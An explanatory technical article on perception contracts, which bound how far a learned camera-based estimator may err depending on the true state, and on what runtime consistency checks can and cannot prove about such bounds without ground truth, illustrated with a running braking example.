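# Checking state-dependent perception error bounds without access to the true state

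## What a perception contract says and why it cannot be checked directly at runtime

A perception contract is a specification for the part of an autonomous system that turns sensor data into estimates. For each physical situation, it specifies which estimates are close enough to the truth for the rest of the system to stay safe. Researchers in formal verification and control theory developed the idea for cars, aircraft and robots that steer by camera. In these systems a neural network supplies the estimates, and nobody knows how to define its correct output in terms of pixels. A contract instead compares the network's estimate with the true value, such as the estimated and actual distance to an obstacle. Engineers can make that comparison in a simulator or on an instrumented test track, but not in operation, because the vehicle relies on a camera and a network when it has no direct access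 to the actual distance. The remaining question is what can be proved about the contract from the data the vehicle does have.

### The closed loop and the two conditions

Three components make up the loop. The plant is the physical system, and its true state x collects the quantities that matter for its motion, such as position, heading and speed. The perception module h takes in sensor data and reports an output y. A camera image depends on light, weather and road surface as well as on the state, so one writes y = h(x, e), where e stands for the environment. The controller g receives only y and computes a steering or braking command from it. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, put the three together in one line:

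x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(x(t), e)))

Here f is the rule that updates the plant's state at each time step. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) analyses a lane-keeping system in which x is the position and heading of an electric car. The perception module is a camera with LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings, and y is the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading relative to the lane. Engineers usually have f and g as formulas or code, but they have h only as a black box that they can run.

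A perception contract is a map M that assigns to every true state x a set M(x) of outputs. Its definition needs a set X of states, a set E of environments, a set X₀ of starting states and a requirement R, which is the set of states that the system must never leave. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, then impose two conditions:

- **Conformance:** h(x, e) ∈ M(x) for every x in X and every e in E.
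- **Correctness:** every run that starts in X₀ and follows x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(y(t))), with any choice of y(t) from M(x(t)), stays in R.

Conformance requires the real perception module to return only allowed outputs, and correctness requires the system to stay safe even if a hypothetical module returns the worst allowed output at every step. If both hold, the real system is safe, because correctness already covers each of its runs. The argument also requires X to contain every state that the real system can reach. This looks circular, since those states depend on the perception module, but Li and colleagues reply that X can start as a very crude overestimate. Miao and colleagues instead impose both conditions on an invariant set R and require that one step from any x in R, under any allowed output, lead back into R. This removes the circularity, because a system that starts in R stays there.

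A small example will serve throughout. A vehicle drives towards an obstacle at true distance x metres, its camera yields an output y, and the contract is

|y − x| ≤ 0.5 + 0.1x

so that M(x) is the interval from 0.9x − 0.5 to 1.1x + 0.5. Suppose that the controller brakes fully at the first output of 17 or less and holds the brakes until the vehicle stands. At any distance up to 15 m, the largest allowed output is 1.1 × 15 + 0.5 = 17. Braking therefore begins, at the latest, with the first output after the vehicle has come within 15 m. If the vehicle needs at most 12 m to stop, counting the ground it covers between two outputs, it halts with at least 3 m to spare. This is a complete correctness proof, and no fact about the neural network enters it.

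In the same example, violating the contract does not always cause an accident. An output of 30 at x = 40 has an error of 10 m, more than the 4.5 m the contract allows, but it causes no harm because the controller has no reason to brake at 40 m. The contract is sufficient for safety but may be far from necessary, so a violation means that the safety proof no longer applies, not that the system is unsafe.

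Enlarging M(x) makes conformance easier to satisfy but correctness harder. If M(x) contains every conceivable output, conformance is trivial, but no controller is safe against arbitrary readings. Correctness is easiest to satisfy when M(x) contains only the true value, but no real camera conforms to that contract. A useful contract sets M(x) between these extremes, at a size that varies with the state.

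### Why the allowed error depends on the state

Perception error depends on the state partly because of optics. An object of width w at distance z appears F·w/z pixels wide in a camera with focal length F, measured in pixels, so an error of one pixel in that width shifts the distance estimate by about z²/(F·w). With F = 250 and a runway 30 m wide, the shift is 12 m at a distance of 300 m and 1.3 m at 100 m. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) reports this effect for a simulated landing with a camera of the same focal length. Its method computes a set certain to contain the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation), and the sets are tighter near the target. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same dependence for aviation certification. It computes a probabilistic upper limit on pose error, analyses how it varies with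 the distance to the runway, and compares it with an alert limit, the largest error that the operation tolerates.

The tolerance also changes along the approach. Li and colleagues studied an automated landing that begins 2.3 km from the touchdown point. Their requirement R is a sequence of rectangular regions that shrink as the aircraft descends, so an error that is harmless at the start would put the aircraft outside its region at the end. In landing, the camera's estimates become more accurate at about the time the requirement tightens, but this is not guaranteed in other tasks.

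In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) point out that a car centred in its lane and aligned with the road can tolerate a larger perception error than a car at the edge or at an angle. This is true if the car only has to stay in the lane. Hsieh and colleagues used a stricter requirement, that the tracking error must never grow from one step to the next, and found nearly the reverse. As the tracking error approached zero, so did the allowed perception error, because a perfectly placed car can only get worse by acting on a wrong estimate. They judged failures to meet the bound there harmless, because the car is safest in those states. Astorga and colleagues later removed the problem by requiring improvement only when the car is far enough from the centre line. The shape of the bound therefore depends on the camera, controller, plant and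 requirement together, and one cannot determine it from the network alone.

Some controllers assume a single constant error bound instead of a state-dependent one. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (2025) describes a family of controllers that rely on a fixed worst-case error over the whole state space, and argues that a state-dependent model represents complex sensors more faithfully. In the running example, a constant bound would have to be 10.5 m to cover every error the contract allows at distances up to 100 m. At 5 m from the obstacle, that bound would admit an output of 15 m, while the state-dependent bound admits at most 6 m.

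### Learning a contract from labelled data

Since h is a black box, researchers construct M from examples, each pairing a true state with the module's output there. Hsieh and colleagues (preprint 2021, published 2022) divided the state space into cells and fitted the centre of M(x) in each cell by linear regression. They then used an optimisation program to find the distance from that centre to the nearest output that would drive the car out of the invariant, and set the radius of M(x) just below this distance. This construction ensures that any output inside M(x) keeps the car in the invariant, but how often the real module's outputs conform by falling inside M(x) has to be measured on test images. In the finest partition, more than 90% of outputs fell inside the set in several cells, but in a band of other cells the set was too small to hold most of them. *Conformal Safety Shielding for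 Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) objects that such a measured percentage comes with no formal statement of how often the real module will conform.

Astorga and colleagues named the perception contract and defined it as a logical formula over two groups of variables, the true values and their estimates. A learning program builds a candidate decision tree that includes all the examples, and a verification engine searches for a case in which an allowed estimate breaks the invariant. These steps repeat until no such case remains.

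Li and colleagues (2023) reverse the order of Hsieh's construction. They first use the data to determine the size of M(x), then check correctness. Their algorithm, DAREPC, also narrows the range of environments if that check fails. Its learning step, LearnContract, takes a target conformance p, a tolerated gap ε and a failure probability δ as inputs.

1. Draw n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) pairs of state and environment from a chosen distribution, and run the perception module on each to obtain outputs yᵢ.
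2. Fit a centre function c(x) to the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) by ordinary regression. It absorbs any systematic bias, such as a camera that reads long at dusk.
3. Compute the leftover distances dᵢ = |yᵢ − c(xᵢ)|.
4. Fit a radius function r(x) to the pairs (xᵢ, dᵢ) by quantile regression, so that a fraction p + ε of the distances lies at or below the curve.

The result is M(x) = {y : |y − c(x)| ≤ r(x)}. Quantile regression estimates a chosen quantile instead of the average that ordinary regression estimates. With q = p + ε, it minimizes a total penalty, where each point above the curve adds q times its distance from the curve and each point below adds (1 − q) times its distance. If q is 0.91, a point above the curve adds about ten times the penalty of a point equally far below, and the curve with the lowest total penalty leaves roughly 9% of the points above it. The running example, with c(x) = x and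 r(x) = 0.5 + 0.1x, has a form that such a procedure might return.

The sample size comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true conformance ≥ measured conformance − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Setting the square root equal to ε and solving for n gives the formula in step 1. For the landing system, Li and colleagues chose p = 90%, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. This gives n = ln(1000)/0.0002 ≈ 34,500 samples, which they rounded up to 40,000. The final contract contained 92.4% of the sampled outputs, above the required 91%. For a drone that flies through gates, whose perception module was more erratic, they settled for p = 70%, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, for which about 5,760 samples suffice. Halving ε quadruples n, whereas making δ ten times smaller in the landing case adds only about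 11,500 samples.

This guarantee is weaker than the conformance in the definition, which covers every state and every environment. Hoeffding's inequality bounds an average over the distribution from which the samples came, so even if no sample violated the contract, violations could still have a probability of up to ε. The inequality also applies only to a contract fixed before anyone draws the samples, while LearnContract fits c and r to the same samples on which it measures conformance. A fresh test set would fix this. Li and colleagues did something close to this when they simulated 30 landings in the environments they had accepted. Of about 30,000 new outputs, 29,590 (98.6%) lay inside the contract, which leaves about 14 violations per landing. All 30 landings met the safety requirement, though one went outside the set of states predicted using the contract.

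Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, kept the learning step and its sample bound but changed the definition of correctness. The system must now converge to a target set as well as stay inside R. The standard certificate for convergence is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V(x) that falls along every run until the system reaches the target. A Lyapunov perception contract is a conformant M for which V falls under every allowed output: ∇V(x)·f(x, y) ≤ −W(x) for all y in M(x), where f now gives the rate of change of x and W is positive everywhere outside the target set. In their landing study, the target was a deviation of less than 3.6 m from the reference trajectory. The controller and the plant must meet a stricter requirement, but conformance is still a statistical claim about a black box.

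Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, criticize the whole line of work for this and call its guarantees probabilistic. Their method uses the geometry of image formation to derive a deterministic error bound for flat objects of known shape, such as traffic signs and runway markings. The bound holds as long as the camera image differs from the ideal image by no more than a set number of pixels. But the ideal image is the one for the true pose, so this condition also depends on something the vehicle cannot access.

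### Where the labels come from, and why they are missing in operation

Every sample in LearnContract includes the true state. In a simulator the true state is already known, because the program that renders the image also sets the camera's position. Hsieh and colleagues generated at least 300 images per cell this way, and Li and colleagues built a photorealistic simulator of their own laboratory for the drone. The 2025 landing study also used Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare, where the runway positions are known. For real vehicles, the true state has to be measured with a more accurate instrument. Hsieh and colleagues mention GPS, and drones can be tracked with motion-capture systems, which use cameras fixed around a room.

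None of this equipment is available once the product is in use. The drone has no motion capture outdoors, and the landing system is meant for airports without expensive landing aids and for flights without GPS. If an accurate independent measurement were available, the controller would normally use it, and the camera's error would matter little. Astorga and colleagues therefore limit direct monitoring of a contract to special environments with enough sensors to determine the true state. They compare the true values in a contract to ghost variables, which in program verification are variables that appear in a program's proof but not in the program when it runs.

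Miao and colleagues state that perception contracts cannot be used for monitoring or corrective action at runtime, because the true state is not available then. They instead use the contract in the opposite direction, from an output to the states that could have produced it. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) describes the same problem for controllers designed to keep the state within a safe set. The safety condition requires the true state, but the controller has only an estimate, whose error is an unknown function of the true state.

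A state-dependent bound is harder to check at runtime than a constant one. With a constant bound of 2 m, only the actual error is unknown. If the bound is 0.5 + 0.1x, the tolerated error is also unknown, because it depends on the true state x.

### One output and three verdicts

Suppose the camera reports a distance of y = 23 m. If the true distance x is 21 m, the error is 2 m and the contract allows 2.6 m, so the output conforms. If x is 20 m, the error is 3 m and the contract allows only 2.5 m, so the output violates the contract. The camera's report is the same in both cases, so it cannot by itself determine whether the output conforms. Substituting y for x in the formula does not solve this, because the error becomes zero and the check passes whatever the camera reports.

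An honest check works with a set C of candidate states, those that the true state may be as far as anyone can tell. It can return three verdicts:

- **Violated:** y ∉ M(x) for every x in C.
- **Satisfied:** y ∈ M(x) for every x in C.
- **Undecided:** y ∈ M(x) for some x in C and y ∉ M(x) for others.

In the example with y = 23, if other evidence places the vehicle between 24 and 26 m from the obstacle, the contract is satisfied, since even at 26 m the error of 3 m is below the tolerance of 3.1 m. If the evidence places the vehicle between 15 and 18 m, the contract is violated, because even at 18 m, the most favourable candidate, the error is 5 m and the tolerance is 2.3 m. If the evidence places it between 20 and 21 m, the verdict is undecided. The first two verdicts are proven only if the candidate set C contains the true state; otherwise they may be false. C must also have at least one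 member, because if it were empty, an output would count as both satisfying and violating the contract.

If the output is the only evidence, C contains every non-negative distance. The verdict is then undecided for every non-negative y, because the contract holds at x = y, where the error is zero, but fails at some other distance, where the error is too large. To reach either of the other verdicts, a check must use evidence besides the current output to exclude states. The vehicle's motion provides such evidence, since a car that was 40 m from the obstacle a tenth of a second ago is not 20 m from it now.

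## What a sequence of outputs and a motion model can prove

The consistent-set test uses the vehicle's motion to detect contract violations. It tracks which true states are possible if every output so far has obeyed the contract. If none remain, at least one output violated the contract. As long as any remain, the test has proved nothing, and it never detects some violations, however long the vehicle drives.

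### The consistent-set test

Besides the contract, the test needs a motion model, which gives the positions a vehicle can reach in one time step from its previous one. The model also takes the controller's commands as input, which anyone with the controller's code can recompute from the outputs. A bounded disturbance covers wind, slopes and slipping wheels. In the running example, the vehicle moves 2 m closer each step, give or take 0.1 m, so from x it moves to a point between x − 2.1 and x − 1.9.

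1. Take the preimage of the first output, the set of all true states at which the contract allows it.
2. Push this set through the motion model, which gives every state the vehicle could now be in.
3. Intersect the result with the preimage of the next output. What remains is the consistent set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with each new output, and raise an alarm if the set becomes empty.

Solving |y − x| ≤ 0.5 + 0.1x for x gives the preimage of an output y as the interval from (y − 0.5)/1.1 to (y + 0.5)/0.9, cut off at zero. An output of 20 therefore places the vehicle between 17.7 and 22.8 m, and one step later between 15.6 and 20.9 m. If the next output is 14, its preimage runs from 12.3 to 16.1 m, and the two intervals overlap between 15.6 and 16.1 m. If the next output is 13, its preimage ends at 15.0 m, so the intervals do not overlap and the set is empty.

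Control engineers know the same test as model invalidation. It began as a way to discard bad models before anyone designed a controller around them, and Harirchi and Ozay (2016), in *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, turned it into a fault detector. Their consistency set contains every sequence of states, noise values, uncertain parameters and operating modes that reproduces the recorded inputs and outputs. A recording is abnormal exactly when this set is empty. Their models allow an uncertain factor in front of the state as well as additive noise, and this is enough to express the running contract exactly:

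y = (1 + 0.1δ)x + η, with |δ| ≤ 1 and |η| ≤ 0.5

The first term gives the part of the tolerance that grows with distance, and the second gives the constant part, so existing theory covers a state-dependent bound of this form.

With one coordinate, the test takes a few subtractions and comparisons per step. For systems with many coordinates, Harirchi and Ozay pass the constraints to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which combine continuous unknowns with yes-or-no choices. The solver checks whether any solution exists, without computing the set of possible states. The answer is exact for their class of models. Older methods that enclose the possible states in a simpler, larger shape raise no false alarms, but they can miss abnormal recordings because the enclosure may still be non-empty when the true set is empty. When M can't be inverted by formula, a learned inverse contract can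 supply the preimages, but its guarantee holds only with high probability.

### What an empty set proves

The outputs 20 and 13 cannot both conform if the motion model is right, but the test does not show whether the first output, the second output or the motion model is wrong. The vehicle may have been at 16 m and then at 14 m, so that the first output was wrong by 4 m where the contract allowed 2.1 m, and the second conformed. It may have been at 20 m and then at 18 m, so that the second output broke the contract. Or both outputs may have conformed and the vehicle covered at least 2.73 m in one step, perhaps because it was rolling downhill. *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models* (2017) extends model invalidation to identifying which of several faults has occurred, but this requires a model of each fault in advance.

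A non-empty consistent set does not prove that the contract has held. The set is sure to contain the true state only if the contract has held so far, which is what the check is meant to establish. Using the set as the candidate set C for the three verdicts would therefore give "satisfied" at every step until the alarm, because step 3 has already removed every state that does not allow the latest output. For example, the outputs 20 and 14 look harmless, but they could also come from a vehicle that moved from 16 m to 14 m, in which case the first output broke the contract.

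Real perception modules occasionally violate learned contracts, as happened about 14 times per landing in the simulations by Li and colleagues (2023). A single such output can remove the true state from the consistent set, and later intersections cannot restore it. The test may then raise an alarm over a violation that did not prevent a safe landing, or continue with a set that excludes the true state. One can restart the test at intervals, but this weakens it by discarding history. One can also raise an alarm only if the outputs remain inconsistent whichever m of them are ignored, but the test then misses a persistent fault whenever ignoring m outputs restores consistency.

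### Errors that show late

Suppose the camera reports 1.3 times the true distance, and the vehicle starts at 20 m and closes exactly 2 m a step without braking. The first output is 26 m, an error of 6 m, but the contract allows only 2.5 m at that distance. Every later output down to x = 4 m also breaches the contract.

| Step | True distance | Output | Error | Allowed error | Consistent set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
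| 0 | 20 m | 26.0 | 6.0 m | 2.5 m | 23.2 to 29.4 m |
| 4 | 12 m | 15.6 | 3.6 m | 1.7 m | 14.8 to 17.9 m |
| 7 | 6 m | 7.8 | 1.8 m | 1.1 m | 8.5 to 9.2 m |
| 8 | 4 m | 5.2 | 1.2 m | 0.9 m | empty |

The test succeeds because the outputs fall by 2.6 m per step, while the motion model allows the distance to shrink by at most 2.1 m per step. A camera that meets its error bound could still produce the outputs before step 8 by overestimating the distance at first and underestimating it later. At step 8 the set becomes empty, because its lower end (6.38 m) is above its upper end (6.33 m). The set was non-empty before then, but it never contained the true distance.

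The controller from the running example brakes at the first output of 17 or less. With a conforming camera, it would brake at 14 m at the latest on this approach. The faulty camera reports 18.2 there, so braking starts one step later, at 12 m. If the vehicle kept its speed instead, the alarm would come four steps after that. The alarm is also a poor indication of how many outputs broke the contract. All nine did, yet deleting either the first or the last would make the remaining eight consistent.

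On an approach from 20 m, the test misses a slightly smaller error. If the camera reads 1.2 times the true distance, the first eight outputs break the contract, but the set is still nonempty at x = 0, where it runs from 0.36 to 0.56 m. Starting at 40 m gives the test more outputs, and it detects the same error at step 19, when the vehicle is 2 m from the obstacle. By then, the outputs have been conforming again since the vehicle came within 5 m.

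What the test can prove also depends on how much history it keeps, which Mitsch and Platzer (2018) analyse with formal proofs in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*. Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with discrete decisions by a controller, and partially observable ones have quantities that no sensor reports exactly. Their simplest monitor checks whether some true value near one measurement could have evolved into some true value near the next. If each measurement may be wrong by Δ, this check can pass n steps in a row while the true value strays up to 2Δ(n + 1) from the model's prediction, because every check starts again with the full uncertainty.

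Their example is an aircraft that measures another aircraft's constant speed to within 0.1. If the measurements creep upwards as 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, each neighbouring pair is possible, since two readings of one speed may differ by 0.2. But no constant speed lies within 0.1 of both 0.5 and 0.8. To catch such drift, Mitsch and Platzer add a rolling estimator, which stores the limits l and u on the difference between the true speed and the latest measurement. When a new measurement v replaces the old one v₀, the limits become

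l = max(−Δ, v₀ − v + l₀) and u = min(Δ, v₀ − v + u₀)

where l₀ and u₀ are the previous limits. This is the consistent-set test for an interval, and two numbers hold all the history it needs. The camera that reads 1.3 times the true distance shows how much this matters. A pairwise check passes it all the way to the obstacle, while the full history exposes it at step 8.

If the camera reads perfectly, however, earlier outputs add nothing in this example. The contract's error bound tightens as the vehicle approaches, so the latest output alone gives narrower limits than any earlier one carried forward. The consistent set is therefore the preimage of the latest output.

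In Mitsch and Platzer's setting, a satisfied monitor guarantees that the safety invariant still holds, provided two conditions are met. The sensors must never err by more than Δ, and a proof made before the system runs must show that the controller is safe for every true value within that margin. The monitor checks whether the physical system behaves like its model, and it assumes the sensor bound. They rely on sensor fusion, the combination of several sensors, to detect faults and correct outliers so that this assumption holds. Checking a perception contract instead assumes the motion model and tests the sensor bound. Their guarantee does not apply to a satisfied monitor in that case, because it presupposes the bound being checked.

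Mitsch and Platzer also tested their monitors in simulations with random disturbances and recorded the disturbances' true values. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With uncertain sensors, 94% of the steps that the monitor passed in a water-tank model were truly free of deviation, as were all of the passed steps in a train-control model.

### Errors that never show

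Suppose the camera reads 4 m too long at every distance. At x = 20 the contract allows an error of 2.5 m, so the output of 24 violates it. The tolerance shrinks as the vehicle approaches, so the error exceeds it by more. But the consistent set never becomes empty, because a vehicle 4 m farther away with a perfect camera would produce the same outputs and move in the same way. The distance x + 4 therefore belongs to the set at every step.

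A camera that reads 4 m too short is detected if it can report negative numbers. Once the vehicle is nearer than 3.5 m, the outputs fall below −0.5, which the contract does not allow at any distance. The limits of the state space thus provide extra evidence, but they expose the less dangerous of the two cameras, since short readings make the vehicle brake early.

Slow drift can go undetected if it stays within the motion model's tolerance. Suppose the vehicle starts at 120 m and closes 2 m a step, and its camera starts with no error but overestimates the distance by another 0.1 m at each step. A perfect camera on a vehicle closing 1.9 m a step would give the same outputs, and the motion model permits that speed. After 50 steps the vehicle is at 20 m and the camera is wrong by 5 m, twice what the contract allows. A looser motion model protects against false alarms on hills and wet roads, but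 it also lets faster drift go undetected.

A constant offset can cause a collision without ever producing an abnormal recording, which is a counterexample to Harirchi and Ozay's suggestion that such faults might not matter much in operation. An offset of 10 m is no more detectable than one of 4 m, and it delays the first output of 17 or less until the vehicle is 6 m from the obstacle. The running example allowed 12 m for stopping, including the roughly 2 m that the vehicle travels between two outputs. A vehicle that needs the remaining 10 m to stop therefore hits the obstacle without having produced any suspicious output.

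### Two histories with the same outputs

These cases are instances of a general limit. Suppose two histories of the true state are both possible under the motion model and lead to the same sequence of outputs, but every output conforms to the contract in the first history and at least one violates it in the second. A monitor that receives only the outputs must give the same answer for both. If it raises an alarm, the alarm is false in the first history, and if it doesn't, it misses the violation in the second. A faster computer or a better algorithm would not remove this limit.

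Without additional information, a monitor that never raises false alarms cannot detect a violation earlier than the consistent-set test. As long as the exact consistent set is non-empty, some conforming history explains all the outputs, so an alarm could be false. The test raises its alarm as soon as no such history exists.

Outputs and a motion model can sometimes prove that the contract is violated, but proving that it holds requires something else that limits where the vehicle might be. Without such a limit, any sequence of outputs could have come from a vehicle much farther away with a badly broken camera, because nothing restricts how a black box may fail.

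A known starting point is one such limit. Suppose the vehicle sets off from a marker exactly 100 m from the obstacle. After k steps, the motion model alone places it between 100 − 2.1k and 100 − 1.9k metres away. This set contains the true distance as long as the motion model is right, so the check can return any of the three verdicts. At step 10 the vehicle is between 79 and 81 m away, and an output of 80 is proven to conform. A camera that reads 10.6 m too long violates the contract from the first output, and the check reports it. But the set grows by 0.2 m a step while the contract's tolerance shrinks. After step 35, at a distance of about 30 m, no output is close enough to every distance in the set for the verdict "satisfied", so the check can no longer confirm the contract even before the vehicle reaches the distances where braking matters.

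Noisy runtime verification deals with a related problem, in which data are damaged before they reach a monitor. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) introduces EDMon, a logic for stating which properties a monitor can still check. It describes four kinds of damage to a sequence of observed states: a state may be lost, duplicated, swapped with its neighbour, or changed into a different state. The last kind, corruption, has no size limit, so if it can occur repeatedly, it can turn any finite sequence into any other of the same length. The values the monitor receives then give no information about the original ones. A perception contract limits corruption, and the consistent-set test can prove something only because it takes that limit as a hypothesis. EDMon is used to determine what remains checkable under an assumed class of damage, whereas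 a contract check has to determine whether the damage stays within its class.

### Observability and diagnosability

Control theory has a standard way to find errors that outputs cannot reveal. A system is observable if its outputs over some period determine its state. To apply this to a faulty camera, one adds the fault to the list of unknowns. For a constant offset b and exact motion, the equations are

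x(t+1) = x(t) − 2, b(t+1) = b(t), y(t) = x(t) + b(t)

With a constant offset b, the outputs depend only on the sum x + b, so raising b by 4 m and lowering x by 4 m changes none of them. Every output adds the same row (1, 1) to the observability matrix, whose rank therefore stays at one although there are two unknowns. With a constant scale factor s, the outputs are y(t) = s·x(t). Since x changes by 2 m between outputs, two successive outputs differ by 2s. If the camera has no other error, a difference of 2.6 m gives s = 1.3.

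This conclusion is weaker when the contract tolerates errors that vary from step to step, because these can resemble a scale factor for a while. That is why the test needed nine outputs to detect the factor of 1.3 and never detected the factor of 1.2 on the approach from 20 m. Even an observable fault may go undetected if the approach is too short for its effect to exceed the tolerance.

Harirchi and Ozay give a condition that accounts for the tolerances. A fault is T-detectable if no sequence of T inputs and outputs is possible both with and without the fault. For the scale factor of 1.3 and a start at 20 m, T is 11. If the vehicle closes as slowly as the model permits, 1.9 m a step, the consistent set becomes empty only at step 10, when the vehicle is 1 m from the obstacle. For the constant offset, no finite T exists. If T exists, a monitor needs only the last T outputs to detect the fault,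 provided the fault persists once it begins. Without a fault model, the monitor has to keep the whole history, and the problem it must solve grows with every step. Engineers can compute T before the system runs by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the search may never end, and proving that no T exists is very hard for systems that switch between modes. Harirchi and Ozay analyse a simplified case without noise or inputs, where they can use known results on observability.

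*Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1995) gives the corresponding definition for systems that move through discrete events, such as a valve opening or a pump starting. Some events are visible to the monitor, while others, including failures, are not. A failure is diagnosable if there is a number n such that, once the failure has occurred and n further events have followed, every history with the same visible events also contains the failure, so the visible events prove that it occurred. A failure is undiagnosable if even one pair of histories, one with the failure and one without, has the same visible events however long the histories continue.

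Under this definition, it matters when a fault begins. A 4 m offset that has always been present cannot be detected, but one that appears between two outputs causes a jump. If the camera correctly reports 12 m and then reports 14 m when the vehicle is at 10 m, the set becomes empty immediately. If it correctly reports 20 m and then reports 22 m when the vehicle is at 18 m, the wider tolerance allows the jump, and the set stays non-empty all the way to the obstacle. The sudden offset is therefore sometimes detectable but not diagnosable, because the definition requires detection after every occurrence.

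### Learned models and the cost of an alarm

The tests so far rely on models simple enough for algebra or a linear solver. *ModelGuard* (Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues, 2021) treats models that are neural networks. It assumes only a Lipschitz constant L, which means that if two inputs are a distance d apart, the network's outputs differ by at most L·d. ModelGuard draws random values for the unknown quantities, such as a car's position and heading, runs the model on each, and compares the predicted data with the recorded data.

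If one prediction matches the data within the tolerance, the data are certainly consistent with the model. If a prediction misses by a distance m beyond the tolerance, no value within m/L of the sampled one can match, so ModelGuard rules out that neighbourhood. Until it finds a match, it reports "inconsistent" with a confidence, which is a lower limit on the share of the search space ruled out. This limit has a small chance of being too high.

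In a contract check, only the "inconsistent" label could prove a violation, and it requires ruling out the whole search space. The "consistent" label is quicker to reach, but it means only that some true state could explain the data, which leaves the verdict open. In a test with laser scans from a real model racecar, Carpenter and colleagues labelled 55 of 88 recordings consistent and reached an average confidence of only about 0.6 on the rest. Confidence was low because each sample rules out little of the space. The network's Lipschitz constant is 64, its outputs lie between −1 and 1, and the tolerance is about 0.19, so one sample can rule out at most 0.028 units in each direction. Covering the space of positions and headings would take about 260,000 samples even if the regions they ruled out did not overlap, or nearly three seconds at 10.6 microseconds per sample. The researchers found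 a consistent label in less than half a second, but judged a high-confidence inconsistent label too slow for use during operation.

They propose treating a recording as suspect if no match turns up quickly. On four runs of the racecar, two of which ended in a crash, an alarm based on this rule would have come three seconds before the car crashed. However, four runs is a small sample, the alarm threshold was hypothetical, and such an alarm is evidence of a fault, not proof. The racecar is also easier to check than the vehicle in the running example, because each scan contains 21 distances while position and heading amount to only three unknowns, so the distances in a single scan can be inconsistent with one another. The vehicle in the running example gets a single distance per reading, which can be inconsistent on its own only if it is negative.

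Some faults also produced recordings that did not contradict the motion model. Of 36 recordings from a simulated underwater craft, 18 came from runs with a damaged fin and 18 from runs without damage. ModelGuard labelled 21 recordings consistent, so at least three from the damaged craft fitted the model within the tolerance.

### Acting on the whole set

A system that cannot tell two histories apart may still act safely in both. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a preprint on mobile phone networks, examines a monitor that hands control from an untrusted learned controller to a verified fallback. An attacker can choose the values of up to q of the monitor's measurement channels. The monitor must guarantee safety, but it must also leave the learned controller in control until the state has actually left its permitted region. For linear models without measurement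 noise, and under an assumption about what the learned controller can make the system do, Al-Eryani proves that a monitor can meet both requirements if and only if the state remains observable with any 2q channels removed.

The proof that the condition is necessary constructs two histories with the same measurements, one safe and one unsafe. It starts from a change in the state that is visible on only 2q channels. In the unsafe history, the attacker controls q of these channels and cancels the change on them. The change still shows on the other q, but a safe system with those q channels under attack could produce the same measurements. Measurement noise does not help the monitor, so the condition is necessary at any noise level. It is sufficient only without noise, since unbounded noise rules out any absolute guarantee.

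If the condition fails, the monitor can still call the fallback whenever any state in the consistent set is too close to danger. This never misses a real danger as long as the true state is in the set, but it interrupts some safe runs. In a simulated network of six cells, a monitor that checked only one state from the set, chosen by the attacker, never intervened, and the system left its safe region at step 16. A monitor that checked the whole set intervened at step 13 and kept the system safe.

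The braking controller in the running example already follows this rule, since it brakes as soon as 15 m is among the candidates. It still fails with the camera that has the 4 m offset. At 14 m the camera reports 18 m, the nearest candidate is 15.9 m, and the vehicle does not brake. The true distance is missing from the set because the set is computed on the assumption that the camera meets the contract. Al-Eryani's set allows for corrupted channels and so retains the true state, but it relies on having other channels. With a single camera that may be wrong by any amount, every distance remains a candidate, so the vehicle could never move. Tolerating even one corrupted channel in this way requires at least three channels in total.

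## Working backwards from one output to the possible true states

Each round of the consistent-set test begins with the preimage of one output. A preimage is also useful without any history, because a controller can act on all the distances that could have produced the output instead of trusting the output. This protects the vehicle from errors the contract allows, but it does not reveal errors the contract forbids. If engineers learn the preimage from data instead of computing it, it can also miss the true state even when the camera conforms to the contract.

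### Inverting the contract by formula

In symbols, the preimage of an output y is

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

The preimage M⁻¹(y) is the set of states x for which M(x) contains the output y. Miao and colleagues prove that it includes the true state if the perception module conforms to its contract. Suppose the system is in state x and environment e, and the module returns y = h(x, e). Conformance means that y lies in M(x), so x belongs to M⁻¹(y) by definition. If the output violates the contract, y lies outside M(x) and the preimage excludes x. The preimage therefore includes the true state exactly when this output obeys the contract.

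In the running example, the preimage of 20 runs from 19.5/1.1 = 17.73 m to 20.5/0.9 = 22.78 m. These limits come from evaluating the error bound at each candidate distance, as the contract requires. Evaluating it only at the output gives a single tolerance of 2.5 m, which would place the vehicle between 17.5 and 22.5 m from the obstacle. That range is wrong at both ends. It excludes 22.7 m, where the error would be 2.7 m and the contract allows 2.77 m, and it includes 17.6 m, where the error would be 2.4 m but the contract allows only 2.26 m.

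For a bound of the form b + ax with a below 1, both ends of the preimage are farther out than the shortcut's, the near end by a(b + ay)/(1 + a) and the far end by a(b + ay)/(1 − a). With a = 0.1, these gaps are about a quarter of a metre. With a = 0.5, the preimage of 20 runs from 13 to 41 m, and the shortcut stops more than 10 m short of the far end. If a is 1 or more, the preimage has no far end, because the tolerance grows at least as fast as the distance. For a braking vehicle, the near end matters, and the shortcut is cautious there. For a drone about to switch off its motors, the danger is being higher than its camera indicates, and the shortcut leaves out the greatest possible heights.

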